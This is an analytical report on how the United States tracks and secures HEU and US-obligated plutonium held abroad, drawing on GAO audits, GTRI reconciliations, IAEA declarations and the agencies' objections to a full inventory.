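The largest unexplained difference is between the 13,000 kilograms that GTRI believed was still abroad in 2013 and the NRC's figure of 6,100 kilograms from six months earlier. GTRI counted more types of HEU, but that can explain only part of the gap of at least 6,900 kilograms. Exports for purposes other than research and test reactors appear to have been about 3,000 kilograms, the difference between the department's total and the NRC's. The true amount could be higher because the NRC's total also includes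 exports after 1996, but only about 5 percent of the exports in its count, or 1,100 kilograms, took place after 1989. Exports for other purposes can therefore explain at most about 4,100 kilograms of the gap, even if none of that HEU ever came back.

If both export totals are right, at least 2,800 kilograms of the gap must have another cause. GTRI might have used the original weight of spent fuel where the NRC used its present weight. It might also have included some of the HEU that the NRC classed as downblended or unreconciled. The two agencies shared information, so they may well have been able to explain the difference to each other. Until they publish that explanation, people outside the government can't safely start from either figure to calculate how much HEU is left today.

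### Removals up to 2026

In May 2026 NNSA reported that it and its predecessor offices had removed or confirmed the disposition of more than 7,350 kilograms of HEU and plutonium since 1996, up from more than 7,166 kilograms in September 2019. The total rose by only about 180 kilograms in more than six years, whereas GTRI had removed 1,581 kilograms in less than five years up to 2013.

Some of the largest shipments took place just before this slowdown. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the United States and Japan announced the removal of more than 500 kilograms of HEU and plutonium at a 2016 summit. Between 2015 and 2019, Canada sent spent HEU fuel from two reactors at Chalk River to Savannah River. AECL, a Canadian government corporation, described this as the program's largest removal of used fuel.

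Subtracting the 7,350 kilograms from any of the estimates of American HEU abroad would be a mistake, because the figure includes plutonium and HEU from other suppliers. *Current Status of the Russian Research Reactor Fuel Return Program*, an Idaho National Laboratory paper, reports that almost 2,300 kilograms of Russian-origin HEU had gone back to Russia. If NNSA's total includes all of that, no more than about 5,050 kilograms came from elsewhere. The total also covers confirmed dispositions, so it may include the 1,352 kilograms that GAO refused to count, which would leave about 3,700 kilograms.

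The latest removal also appears inconsistent with the older lists. In May 2026 NNSA announced that it had removed all enriched uranium from Venezuela, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026). The material was 13.5 kilograms of uranium in spent fuel from the RV-1 research reactor, and NNSA described it as "enriched to just above 20%." That would make it HEU, but Matos listed the reactor in 1994 as having only LEU, and GAO wrote in 2004 that the United States had exported LEU but not HEU to Venezuela.

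Rounding may explain the discrepancy. Matos listed RV-1's fuel as LEU but gave its enrichment as 20 percent, which is the threshold for HEU. Fuel with a nominal enrichment of 20 percent could be slightly above or below that figure. Also, if NNSA was describing the fuel before irradiation, burnup may since have turned it into LEU. An inventory can avoid this confusion by recording the measured enrichment and the measurement date as well as the category.

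The quantities do not match either. The 1994 forecast was that RV-1 would have 120 fuel elements containing 81 kilograms of uranium by January 1996, six times what NNSA removed 30 years later. Some of the fuel may have left Venezuela in the meantime, or the forecast may have been wrong about this reactor.

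## Plutonium made from US-supplied fuel

Most US-obligated plutonium formed abroad in reactors that used American fuel or equipment, so a count of it can't start from a list of American shipments, as every count of exported HEU does. Accounting for it requires calculating how much formed, determining how much of that the United States has rights over, and tracking that share through a reprocessing plant and possibly into another country.

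GAO found that from 1980 through 1994 Japan sent EURATOM countries about 4.7 million kilograms of US-origin nuclear material for reprocessing, and 37,187 kilograms of US-origin plutonium. "US-obligated" would be more accurate for plutonium that formed in Japanese reactors. The plutonium weighed about 0.8 percent as much as the other material, which is close to the share in spent power reactor fuel, so it was probably still inside the fuel when it left Japan.

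Plutonium also decays much faster than uranium-235. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14 years. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026) reports that Japan's stock in Britain fell from 21,713 to 21,693 kilograms during 2025, although the only shipment to Japan that year came from France. The figures allow for decay, which probably explains the change. An auditor who ignored decay would think 20 kilograms were missing, which is ten times the Category I threshold.

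### How the obligation passes to the plutonium

When a reactor burns a mixture of American and other uranium, nobody can tell which atoms of plutonium came from which supplier's fuel. Governments therefore divide the plutonium by a formula. Euratom and the United States' *Agreement for Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy*, in force since April 1996, contains one that applies when the United States did not supply the reactor:

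US-obligated share of the plutonium = US-obligated material used to produce it ÷ all the material so used

Suppose a batch of fuel contains 20,000 kilograms of uranium, of which 8,000 kilograms, or 40 percent, is US-obligated. If the spent fuel contains 200 kilograms of plutonium, the United States has rights over 40 percent of it, or 80 kilograms. But if the United States supplied the reactor under the agreement, all the plutonium is US-obligated, whatever the origin of the fuel.

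| Supplier of the reactor | US-obligated uranium in the fuel | Plutonium formed (kg) | US-obligated plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another country | 40% | 200 | 80 |
| United States | 40% | 200 | 200 |
| United States | None | 200 | 200 |

The agreements differ on what counts as supplying the reactor. The EURATOM text defines equipment as a complete reactor, plus anything else the two sides jointly designate. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement for Cooperation in Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (2018), Britain's separate agreement with the United States, also lists parts such as pressure vessels and primary coolant pumps. On a plain reading, a single American primary coolant pump supplied under that agreement could bring all of a British reactor's plutonium under US obligation.

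The British agreement uses the same ratio and extends it to "subsequent generations" of material. If an operator makes half of a new batch of fuel from recovered uranium that is 40 percent US-obligated, and the other half from uranium with no US obligation, the batch is 20 percent US-obligated, and so is the plutonium that forms in it. The accountant therefore needs the history of the earlier fuel as well as the new purchase records.

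Several suppliers can have rights over the same plutonium. If all the uranium in the first example came from Australian mines, Australia could have a claim on all 200 kilograms while the United States had a claim on 80. These claims overlap, so adding them would give 280 kilograms of obligated plutonium from fuel that contained only 200. Euratom and the United States promised to try to avoid difficulties from overlapping obligations.

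The ratio governs US rights over reprocessing, altering and storing the plutonium, and the right to demand its return. For safeguards, peaceful use and physical protection, the EURATOM agreement lets the parties meet their obligations "without specific tracking" of plutonium from reactors that the other side did not supply. This is sensible for those purposes, because if EURATOM protects all 200 kilograms to the agreed standard, it does not need to identify the 80 attributed to US-supplied fuel. But the provision also lets EURATOM comply with much of the agreement without producing the figures needed for an inventory.

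The agreement also provides for international exchanges of obligations, so a site's US-obligated balance can change after the plutonium forms. The utility may know the original share, and the reprocessing plant may know how much plutonium it recovered, but an inventory has to combine their records with any later exchanges.

### The 250 tonnes

In 1995 an official US assessment that accompanied the proposed EURATOM agreement estimated that plants would separate 250 tonnes of US-obligated plutonium from European and Japanese power reactor fuel over the next 10 to 20 years. In 2011 GAO concluded that US agencies could not tell which countries or plants in Europe held it.

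Today's stock of separated plutonium would be smaller than the projected 250 tonnes even if plants had separated all of it on schedule. The plutonium was intended for civilian energy programs, which mix it with uranium to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel and burn it in reactors. GAO did not report how much of the projected total had been separated by 2011, or how much remained.

The United States did have some information about where the plutonium might be. An annex to the agreement names the European plants approved for reprocessing: La Hague and Marcoule in France, and Sellafield and Dounreay in Britain. La Hague and Sellafield had more than 90 percent of the listed capacity. The annex also names plants in Belgium, Germany, France and Britain that could make plutonium into fuel. To add a plant, EURATOM had to give the United States the plant's name, location and capacity.

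Each side also had to give the other a list of facilities where it might store separated plutonium or HEU. Clinton (1995), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, told Congress that the EURATOM list was confidential and that he was sending it directly to two committees. American officials therefore had lists of permitted sites. This is consistent with GAO's finding, because the lists did not show how much US-obligated plutonium was at each site, or whether a site had any.

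Reprocessing did not reveal those quantities either, because the agreement gave advance consent for it at the listed plants. EURATOM's single total for all its members could not show how much material was at La Hague.

Government files may hold a better starting point for reconstructing the account. The 1996 agreement replaced several older ones and required both sides to approve inventories of the nuclear material carried over from them. Those inventories should have included the US-obligated plutonium that already existed. They would not cover plutonium that formed later, and the agreement did not specify a breakdown by site.

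### The unfinished inventory

GTRI left plutonium out of its 2013 HEU reconciliation, although it called the size and rapid growth of civilian plutonium stocks "particularly troubling." According to GAO, worldwide stocks had grown by 100,000 kilograms in 15 years to about 310,000 kilograms. GTRI said in a May 2013 document that it planned to account for all civilian plutonium by the end of 2016.

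In September 2015, GAO reported that the agencies had still not completed an inventory of US-obligated plutonium. GTRI ended that year, and the department missed the 2016 target for finishing the work. In June 2017, officials told GAO that the department had begun to reconcile US plutonium overseas but would need several years to finish.

GAO nevertheless closed its recommendation for a baseline inventory as "implemented," citing the HEU report and the start of work on plutonium. The label means GAO considered the department's actions consistent with the recommendation, but it is not evidence that anyone had completed a plutonium inventory. GAO closed two related recommendations as not implemented because, by September 2016, the agencies had neither arranged annual reporting by facility nor created a central repository for overseas inventories.

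GAO's public record of these recommendations has no later entry on the plutonium work, so it is unclear whether the department finished after 2017, stopped, or produced a classified result.

The task may also have changed. GTRI's 2013 plan was to account for all civilian plutonium, but the department told GAO in 2017 that it was reconciling US plutonium. A count of all civilian plutonium could start from figures that governments already publish, while counting the US-obligated part also requires the fuel histories and exchange records that determine each country's share.

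### What governments declare to the IAEA

Most of the published figures come from voluntary declarations under the Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium, usually known by their IAEA document number, INFCIRC/549. Nine governments began discussing the guidelines in 1994. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* lists the diplomatic notes those governments sent in late 1997 and the annual statements that followed. The IAEA publishes the declarations, unlike the confidential accounts it receives for safeguards.

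A government reports its separated plutonium in four categories: in store at reprocessing plants, in production at fuel plants, in unused MOX fuel and finished products, and held elsewhere. It also lists foreign-owned plutonium in the country, its own plutonium abroad, and plutonium in international transit, and estimates the plutonium in its spent civilian fuel. The reporting form has no line for supplier obligations, so it does not show how much of the total is US-obligated.

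The newest set of declarations covering most of the nine countries is for the end of 2024. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' summary, *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), gives a total of about 379 tonnes of separated civilian plutonium, 5 tonnes more than a year earlier. Japan's Cabinet Office has also compiled the estimates for spent fuel.

| Country | Separated plutonium in the country (tonnes) | Plutonium in spent fuel (tonnes) |
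|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 140.9 | 31 |
| France | 113.7 | 311.8 |
| Russia | 66.1 | 208 |
| United States | 49.4 | 841 |
| Japan | 8.6 | 191 |
| Germany | 0 | 130.6 |
| Belgium | Less than 0.05 in each category | 50 |
| Switzerland | Less than 0.002 | 24 |
| China | Not reported | Not reported |

China last declared its holdings for the end of 2016, reporting 40.9 kilograms. The declarations also omit countries outside the nine and plutonium that governments have kept for weapons. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts the world total of separated plutonium, civilian and military, at about 570 tonnes at the start of 2025.

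Britain, France and Japan together declared about 263 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024. The total's closeness to the 250 tonnes projected in 1995 means little, because it includes plutonium from every supplier's fuel and excludes plutonium that reactors have already burned. It is an upper limit on the separated US-obligated plutonium the three countries held at that date, and the declarations do not provide a minimum.

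The lines on foreign ownership help avoid double counting. At the end of 2024 Japan owned 44.4 tonnes of plutonium, but 35.8 tonnes of it was in Britain and France and already appeared in their totals. The declarations match reasonably well. Japan reported 21.7 tonnes in Britain, which declared 24.1 tonnes of foreign plutonium, and 14.1 tonnes in France, which declared 14.45 tonnes. Germany, however, does not declare its plutonium abroad, which IPFM says is believed to be less than 1 tonne.

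Ownership also doesn't reliably show which plutonium carries US obligations. A French company may own plutonium that formed in US-supplied uranium, and the United States would have rights over it even though France reported it as French. Some of the Japanese-owned plutonium in France may carry no US obligation. Counting only foreign-owned plutonium could therefore miss some US-obligated material and include some that isn't US-obligated.

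Japan has already published its plutonium figures for the end of 2025. During the year it moved about 1.3 tonnes of plutonium in MOX fuel from France to the Takahama nuclear power station. Its domestic stock rose from 8.6 to 9.9 tonnes, its stock abroad fell to 34.5 tonnes, and the total stayed at 44.4 tonnes. The report names the receiving utility and gives quantities in kilograms by type of facility, much more detail than the guidelines require, but it does not divide the plutonium by supplier obligation.

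Japan also publishes its accounting differences. In 2025 its reprocessing facilities recorded 3.2 kilograms of plutonium as unaccounted for, which is less than 0.1 percent of a stock of about 3,780 kilograms but more than the 2-kilogram Category I threshold. The standard INFCIRC/549 form could not show a difference this small, because governments round separated plutonium to the nearest 100 kilograms. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the IAEA found no indication of diversion in Japan that year.

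US-obligated plutonium in Britain, which has the largest declared plutonium stock, may now be easier for the United States to count than when Britain belonged to EURATOM. Britain's own agreement with the United States requires each side to keep an inventory of all the material covered and to report it on request. Either side can also ask the other to let the IAEA supply information about that inventory. If the United States requests the inventory, Britain's report should include the total for US-obligated plutonium, which is missing from its public declaration. The agreement does not say that the report must break down this total by site, though Britain must separately list the facilities allowed to store the plutonium.

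## Checking sites in person

The United States also sends officials to foreign sites that hold its material. The teams assess security by checking whether guards, barriers and alarms would protect the material from theft. They do not measure how much material is there, so their visits do not settle disagreements between two sets of records.

### What a visit examines

The visits began in 1974. The Department of Energy usually leads the teams, which include officials from the State Department, the NRC and the national laboratories. A slide in NNSA's briefing *International Nuclear Security Program* (2012) lists more than 170 visits in 48 countries. The speaker's notes for that slide give the number as 130, perhaps because nobody had updated them.

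GAO's account suggests that a visit usually goes like this:

1. The Department of Energy asks for a visit, and the State Department arranges it with the partner government.
2. The team discusses the country's nuclear security rules with that government.
3. The team goes to selected sites, most often research reactors with HEU, and observes the protection there.
4. It briefs the government on its findings and may recommend improvements. The government decides whether the site's operator attends.

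The team compares what it sees with the IAEA's security guidelines, which recommend vaults, perimeter barriers, intrusion sensors, alarms and trained guards. The guidelines are voluntary, but NRC export rules require recipients to provide comparable protection. NNSA assesses sites against the current edition. The IAEA strengthened the guidelines in 2011, adding topics such as cybersecurity and attacks from a distance, so an unchanged site that met the previous edition could fail a later visit.

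At one site, a team recommended perimeter fences with sensors between them, video cameras and vehicle barriers. GAO's auditors later visited the site and saw workers putting up a 12-foot fence, as well as an armed guard outside the building that held Category I material. The auditors could confirm these improvements even though the country did not let them into the building, but they could not have confirmed how much uranium was inside.

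A team needs a rough idea of how much material a site holds, because the guidelines recommend stronger protection for larger quantities. But Category I has no upper limit, so it includes both a site with 6 kilograms of uranium-235 in fresh HEU and one with 600 kilograms, and a team can judge either without knowing the exact amount. NRC rules also let officials judge security for a country as a whole, using visits to a few sites as evidence about the rest. That is defensible where one regulator sets the rules for every site, but the quantity in one storeroom is not evidence of the quantity in another.

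Visits can still help with an inventory. Some visit records note how much US material a site held at the time, and GAO used those notes in its estimates. The 2011 guidelines also cover material accounting, so a team may learn whether an operator's records are reliable. The State Department said that visits confirmed quantities, but they can do so only where the team recorded the stock, and only for the date of the visit.

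### Access by consent

Most cooperation agreements require both sides to review and consult on whether physical protection is adequate. The United States requests visits under that clause, but the clause does not require the partner to open a particular building. Three agreements from before 1978 do not even require the partner to maintain adequate security.

GAO cites India as an exception. A document negotiated under the 2008 US-India agreement provides for "consultation visits" at two plants for reprocessing US-obligated material. This shows that a partner will sometimes agree in writing to visits, but the precedent is narrow because it doesn't cover other sites with American material.

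Japan's 1988 agreement lets either government do its own accounting of the material, which a security visit does not allow, but only if that government learns that the IAEA is not applying the required safeguards. It may then have access to the places and data it needs, and may take its own measurements. Officials told GAO that the United States had never used such fallback arrangements with any partner because it had never found the IAEA unable to do its job.

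The United States has more influence when a partner wants something from it. GAO found two cases since 2000 in which a partner applied for American HEU and a US team then visited the site. Another team visited a site that expected a large increase in its US plutonium. Fewer reactors now need American HEU, and US influence is weakest where the material has sat in storage for decades and the owner wants no more. Requests for LEU have increased, and the agencies have begun to give priority to visiting countries that make them. Those visits may be useful, but they do not necessarily take teams to the old HEU.

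Partners have reacted differently to the visits. Officials in one country told GAO they had learned "quite a lot" from a visit. Representatives at another site called the visit a "tour" and said the team had left no written observations. The Department of Energy disputed that description, saying the government concerned was well aware of the in-depth assessment. By February 2011, the department had begun giving its briefing slides to foreign officials. In the early 2000s, the supervisor of a research reactor with numerous security problems rejected a team's assessment, arguing that security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the guidelines were open to interpretation.

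The State Department told GAO in 2011 that partners had granted access to every site the teams had asked to visit. In 2015, the Department of Energy told GAO that political circumstances had delayed or prevented some visits. Access may have become harder, or the agencies may have begun asking to visit more difficult sites. A perfect record of approvals is weak evidence of good access unless the agencies asked to visit all the important sites, and GAO found it unclear in 2015 whether they had.

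### The record to 2010

US teams made 55 visits from 1994 through 2010. They found that sites met the guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21. The results of the other 7 are unknown because the team could not assess the site or the agencies' documentation was missing.

Sites passed on 56 percent of the visits with a known result. That rate is not a reliable estimate for all foreign sites with US material. The agencies gave priority to large stocks and to places with known weaknesses, which could make the results look worse than average. But the results also exclude any site whose owner would not have let a team in, which could make them look better.

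In 1987 the NRC recommended that teams return at least every five years to each country with a Category I quantity of US material. The agencies adopted this as a goal but never checked whether they were meeting it. When GAO checked the years 1987 through 2010, it found that they had met the goal for 2 countries and missed it for 21.

The auditors had no inventory, so they used NMMSS transactions, records of returned fuel and visit reports to estimate which countries held Category I quantities and for how long. They adjusted the results after hearing from officials. Some countries may have seemed to hold fresh HEU after they had irradiated it, because NMMSS does not record irradiation. Still, the agencies were making too few visits. If all 23 countries had held Category I quantities throughout 1994 to 2010, the goal would have required at least three visits to each, or 69 in total. The teams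 made only 55, including visits to other countries.

GAO also identified 12 facilities that NMMSS listed as recipients of Category I quantities of HEU and that no US team had ever visited. Some may have used or returned the material since. GTRI confirmed that four other facilities still held Category I quantities and would keep them because the United States had no disposition pathway for the material. GAO found no record of a US team visiting these four either. GTRI considered their security adequate compared with other sites around the world.

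The agencies have other sources of information, including trips by laboratory experts, reports from embassy staff, and advisory missions that the IAEA organizes at a country's request. By the end of 2010, the IAEA had completed 49 such missions in about 30 countries, often with American experts on the team. But GAO reported that in three countries that received US material before 1978, security measures were unknown or no US team had visited the sites for decades.

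Follow-up was slow as well. After the 21 visits on which a site fell short, the outcomes were:

| What happened next | Cases |
|---|---|
| A team returned after five years or more | 13 |
| GTRI or its predecessor removed the material within five years | 3 |
| A team returned within five years | 2 |
| Five years had not yet passed | 2 |
| GAO gave no explanation | 1 |

Removing the material is a better outcome than a second visit, so those three cases count in the agencies' favor. The Department of Energy also complained that GAO had ignored informal visits and improvements made between assessments. That is a fair objection to treating all 13 sites as insecure for five years, but it does not explain why teams formally rechecked only two sites on time.

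Department officials preferred to measure success by whether material had been stolen. They said the last theft of US nuclear material from a foreign site was in the 1970s, when someone took two LEU fuel rods. They also reported that the site was still well below the guidelines in 1990. GAO considered reported thefts a poor measure because the accounts of what each site held were so limited.

### The 2015 results

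GAO examined the visits again in 2015 and found better results. Teams had made 53 assessments at 43 sites in six years, almost three times the earlier annual rate.

| | 1994 through 2010 | April 2009 through March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 55 | 53 |
| Average per year | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| What GAO counted | Every visit | Each site's initial visit |
| Met the guidelines | 27 | 32 |
| Did not meet them | 21 | 13 |
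| Result unknown | 7 | None reported |

The 2015 figures add up to 45 sites, but GAO gave the total as 43 and did not explain the difference. The pass rate is 74 percent if the total is 43 and 71 percent if it is 45. GAO called this an improvement, and it probably was, but the two audits counted different things and their periods overlap by 21 months. Six of the 13 sites that fell short held Category I quantities.

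The sites without recent visits are more worrying. GAO identified 4 Category I and 7 Category II sites that no US team had visited in at least 20 years. They held 3,588 kilograms of US-origin HEU, of which 2,261 kilograms was unirradiated and 1,327 kilograms irradiated. GTRI's 2013 reconciliation had found 3,526 kilograms of unirradiated US-origin HEU abroad. If the two audits' figures cover the same stock, almost two thirds of the unirradiated HEU was at these 11 sites.

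Nearly all of that fresh HEU must have been at the four Category I sites. A Category II site has less than 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in fresh HEU, which means less than 25 kilograms of uranium at the minimum enrichment of 20 percent. The seven Category II sites together could therefore have held at most about 175 kilograms. That leaves an average of more than 500 kilograms at each Category I site, so visiting those four sites would have covered most of the unassessed fresh material.

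Measuring progress by country can hide gaps like these, because a trip to one reactor counts as a visit to the country even if the team never sees a much larger store elsewhere. In the same audit, GAO found that since March 2010 teams had visited all seven countries it identified as having Category I quantities of US-origin HEU. But the Department of Energy described the goal as visiting every Category I site every five years, and the agencies had fallen far short of that at the four unvisited sites.

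The United States had no recent assessment of its own that it could use to compare the 11 sites with those it was already clearing. The 11 sites were not necessarily insecure. Some may have had excellent protection, and national regulators may have inspected them often.

### Visits and inventories depend on each other

The agencies need to know where the material is to choose which sites to visit, and how well each site protects it to decide which stocks to remove first. GAO warned in 2011 that the lack of an inventory made it harder to set priorities for visits, and in 2015 that without visits the agencies could not be sure they were removing the most vulnerable material.

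If country A transferred US nuclear material to country B without reporting it, a security team working from the export record would inspect A's storeroom and have no reason to ask B for a visit. Officials told GAO that, in practice, they had no list of the foreign facilities that store US HEU or separated plutonium, apart from those named in one partner's agreement.

Missing visits can distort removal priorities in turn. Suppose two sites hold identical stocks of material in GTRI's second most attractive class, which needed at least 4 points to receive priority 1B:

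| | Site X | Site Y |
|---|---|---|
| Latest visit | Last year | None |
| Points for weak security | 3, from the visit | 1, assumed |
| Points for threat and location | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 |
| Priority 1B? | Yes | No |

If a visit to site Y would have found security bad enough for 4 points, Y's total would be 5 and its material should be removed before site X's. But GTRI would remove X's material first because X had let a team in.

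The problem is less severe for the most attractive material, because its priority for removal did not depend on security. GTRI could plan to remove that material without waiting for a site visit, as long as it knew the material existed.

The agencies can also start an inventory without visiting sites. GTRI completed its 2013 reconciliation while many important sites remained unvisited. In 2011 GAO could list only facilities that had once received Category I shipments, but by 2015 it could state how many kilograms of material were at the sites without recent visits. A rough inventory is enough to pick the next sites to assess, and those assessments can then change the order of removals. The department's method for scheduling visits allows for this, since one of its factors is a lack of information about a site's security.

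### What became of the recommendations

In 2009 the Department of Energy had a list of 10 priority countries for visits, but it had not discussed the list with the State Department or the NRC. The agencies initially rejected most of GAO's 2011 recommendations. By January 2012 the department agreed in principle with several of them. It told GAO that it had started regular calls with the other agencies and had asked a national laboratory to collect information on past visits. The table gives the outcomes GAO later recorded, including the outcome of the 2015 recommendation.

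| Recommendation | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visit Category I sites that teams had not seen (2011) | Implemented | Teams visited all such sites as far as access allowed |
| Set formal goals and a process for choosing sites (2011) | Implemented | The department issued a method with four criteria in September 2012 |
| Review performance against the goals (2011) | Implemented | Teams had worked to visit every Category I country within five years |
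| Seek access rights in new agreements (2011) | Not implemented | The State Department believed partners would refuse |
| Consider a law requiring access rights (2011) | Not implemented | Congress had not acted by September 2016 |
| Visit Category I and II sites not seen for over five years (2015) | Implemented | GAO cited work completed in fiscal year 2014 |

The agencies improved how they planned visits but gained no new right to make them. GAO checked the cooperation agreements that took effect after its 2011 audit and found that none contained the access terms it had recommended. The agencies had objected that partners would demand the same access to American sites.

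The last entry in the table is weak evidence that the work was completed. In September 2015 the Department of Energy said it considered the new recommendation closed because it already had a schedule and priorities for visits. GAO disagreed, citing the 11 sites. GAO later closed the recommendation anyway, but its explanation describes the response to its 2011 audit and work that ended a year before the 2015 audit came out. GAO used the same explanation to close a separate recommendation about removal priorities, which suggests a clerical error.

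In October 2015, Alissa Tabirian reported in the trade publication *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor* that a US team planned a further visit, to a Category I site, within six months. GAO does not mention that visit in its explanation or give a date for a visit to any of the 11 sites, so the word "implemented" is not evidence that anyone has assessed how well their 3,588 kilograms are protected.

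## The case against a complete inventory, and GAO's reply

The agencies that had failed to give GAO an inventory also argued that they did not need one. GAO sent them a draft of its audit in the summer of 2011 and printed their replies in the final report. The NRC's reply is dated July 27, the State Department's is dated August 1, and NNSA's, on behalf of the Department of Energy, is dated August 5.

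GAO wrote that the agencies believed comprehensive tracking was "impractical and unwarranted." The Arms Control Association's news article *GAO Finds Gaps in U.S. Nuclear Tracking*, published the following month, attributed that view to all three agencies. Their letters were more guarded. NNSA called a comprehensive inventory "neither practical nor always necessary," and the NRC wrote that it was neither practical nor critical to security "in all cases." The State Department called GAO's inventory proposals unnecessary but did not say they were impractical.

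### What GAO wanted counted

GAO made four requests about inventories:

- Congress should consider directing the Department of Energy and the NRC to complete a full accounting of weapon-usable US material abroad.
- The agencies should establish a baseline inventory of weapon-usable material with each partner that had no annual reconciliation, and then reconcile inventories with that partner every year, facility by facility.
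- The five partners that already had annual reconciliations should report weapon-usable material by facility where possible.
- The Department of Energy should develop one official database for inventories overseas, either in NMMSS or elsewhere.

GAO was mainly concerned about HEU and separated plutonium, but it sometimes used broader wording. It proposed new annual reconciliations and a database covering "nuclear material," which could include the plutonium in spent power reactor fuel. The agencies could therefore reasonably read the proposals as a plan for a worldwide register of all material under US obligation, and they directed much of their criticism at that plan.

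GAO and the NRC held similar views on HEU itself, and GAO's reply quoted the NRC's statement that inventories of such material were very important.

### Would partners agree?

The NRC's practical objection was largely diplomatic. Negotiating facility-level terms would take a sustained effort, and each government would decide whether a change served its own interests. The NRC noted that the foreign officials GAO interviewed had accepted only that governments could reconcile national totals, and had not asked for more intrusive accounting or offered to reopen their agreements.

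GAO replied that the United States already exchanged balances with five partners, and that its exchange with one of them covered individual facilities. It also saw an opportunity to ask for better terms, because the United States had recently signed agreements with India and Russia and would soon have to renegotiate those with Peru and South Korea.

The five exchanges show that reconciliation works with some partners, but not that the other 21 would agree to it. The interviews are also weak evidence, because GAO spoke to officials from five partners about working with the United States on accounting and cautioned that their views might not represent those of other partners. If the NRC read the interviews correctly, an obvious compromise was for the United States to offer the remaining 21 national-level reconciliations. Neither the NRC nor NNSA proposed this in its letter.

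### Were IAEA safeguards enough?

NNSA wrote that IAEA inspections, surveillance and reporting already served as an effective tracking system that had "long proved its worth." The NRC made the same argument and complained that GAO did not treat safeguards as an additional tool.

GAO answered that safeguards were important but could neither identify US-obligated material nor ensure that a site could keep out thieves.

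GAO is more persuasive here, because the United States has rights that the IAEA does not enforce. A partner could move American HEU to another country without asking for US consent and declare the transfer correctly to the IAEA, which would have no reason to object. Only a comparison with American records would show that the partner had not asked for consent.

### Legal authority

The NRC said GAO faulted the agencies for not doing things that US law and the cooperation agreements "neither authorized nor required." GAO agreed that the law did not require an inventory, but said it was not proposing anything unlawful, since the agencies could extend their existing work with willing partners or negotiate new terms. If negotiation failed, Congress could amend the Atomic Energy Act.

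The NRC was right that the law did not require an inventory, but wrong to suggest that the agencies had no authority to seek one. The NRC wrote in its letter that importing countries had not agreed to supply the information, yet 23 of the 27 agreements provided for inventory reports on request.

The NRC also pointed out that the government must approve the location of any Category I material before export, and that partners must report changes in the material's form unless they have advance consent. GAO replied that checks made at licensing or transfer offer no guarantee about conditions later in an agreement that may last 30 years. GAO was discussing security, but the point applies equally to location.

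### Reciprocity

Most cooperation agreements bind both sides to the same terms, so a partner that reports its holdings by facility can ask the United States to do the same. Department of Energy officials gave GAO the example of Australia, which supplies uranium to many American companies. Australia would have to report on a few facilities with US material, while the United States would have to report on hundreds with Australian material. The officials said exchanging facility-level reports was manageable with one other partner because little of that country's material was in the United States.

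The NRC also objected that GAO's proposals might require the United States to tell dozens of countries how much HEU or separated plutonium a particular American facility holds, and in what form. The NRC treats these details as protected or classified information, and most of those countries were not authorized to receive them.

The concerns about workload and secrecy apply mostly to different materials. Suppose that a partner has American material at 3 sites and the United States has that partner's material at 300, of which only 4 hold HEU or separated plutonium:

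| What the two sides report | Entries from the partner | Entries from the United States | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear material | 3 | 300 | Workload |
| HEU and separated plutonium only | Up to 3 | 4 | Secrecy |

Limiting the exchange to weapon-usable material, as GAO proposed for the five existing reconciliations, would remove nearly all the work, but the remaining entries would be those the United States is least willing to share. The Australian example is therefore a good argument against facility-level reporting of all nuclear material, but it is weak evidence that an HEU exchange would be burdensome.

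GAO accepted that reciprocity was a legitimate concern and added a sentence to its recommendations urging "careful consideration" of the effect of reciprocity clauses on national security. But it attached that sentence to its proposal for access by security teams and left the inventory recommendations unchanged. It also did not explain how the United States could exchange classified details for each site, which left the agencies' objection about secrecy largely unanswered.

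### Cost and competitiveness

NNSA said the new system would be "highly costly" because NMMSS would need more staff and equipment. The NRC expected the system to require new software and extra staff at several agencies, and criticized GAO for not estimating the expense.

GAO replied that the Department of Energy and the NRC had not done any analysis to support their claim. GAO acknowledged that it had not done a cost-benefit analysis either. NMMSS staff had told GAO that the database could already hold foreign inventories. GAO saw no evidence that adding them would necessarily be expensive, and thought some spending would be justified given the billions of dollars the government had already spent on securing nuclear material abroad and detecting smuggling.

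GAO's reply addresses the database better than the rest of the work. Entering a balance costs little, but officials would first have to negotiate to obtain it, compare it with American records and investigate any differences. Neither side estimated the cost of those tasks.

GAO later reported that GTRI had spent about $531 million, in 2014 dollars, to remove or dispose of 1,616 kilograms of HEU and plutonium between April 2009 and December 2013, or roughly $330,000 per kilogram. An inventory costing $5 million, a purely illustrative figure, would have added less than 1 percent to that spending and could have paid for itself by preventing a few mistakes about what to remove. A permanent system covering all spent fuel could have cost far more.

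The State Department argued that GAO's recommendations would hurt American exporters, lead to job losses and reduce US influence, because a country with a choice of suppliers would buy from one with lighter conditions. GAO noted that the department had provided no further information to support this, and said that commercial goals should never take priority over security.

Australia is a partial counterexample, because its strict reporting requirements had evidently not driven its customers away. But Australia sells uranium, whereas American companies also sell reactors and fuel services, and buyers might react differently in those markets. The State Department's warning was also at least as much about access for security teams as about reporting, and a government might well object more to foreign inspectors than to annual reporting.

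### The absence of known thefts

The NRC said GAO had not shown that any partner had diverted American material or was likely to, and Department of Energy officials pointed to the lack of known thefts since the 1970s. GAO considered that weak evidence because accounting at foreign sites was so limited.

The more likely someone would be to notice and report a theft, the more reassuring the lack of reports is. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that someone has stolen material from a group of sites, and then learns that nobody has reported a theft.

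| Chance that a theft would be noticed and reported | Remaining chance of a theft after no report |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 7.2% |

The last figure can be worked out using 1,000 such groups of sites. If 100 groups have had thefts and 30 of those are detected, 970 groups have no report. Of these, 70, or 7.2 percent, have had a theft. The absence of reports is strong evidence that the material is safe when detection is good, but it changes the estimate only slightly when detection is poor.

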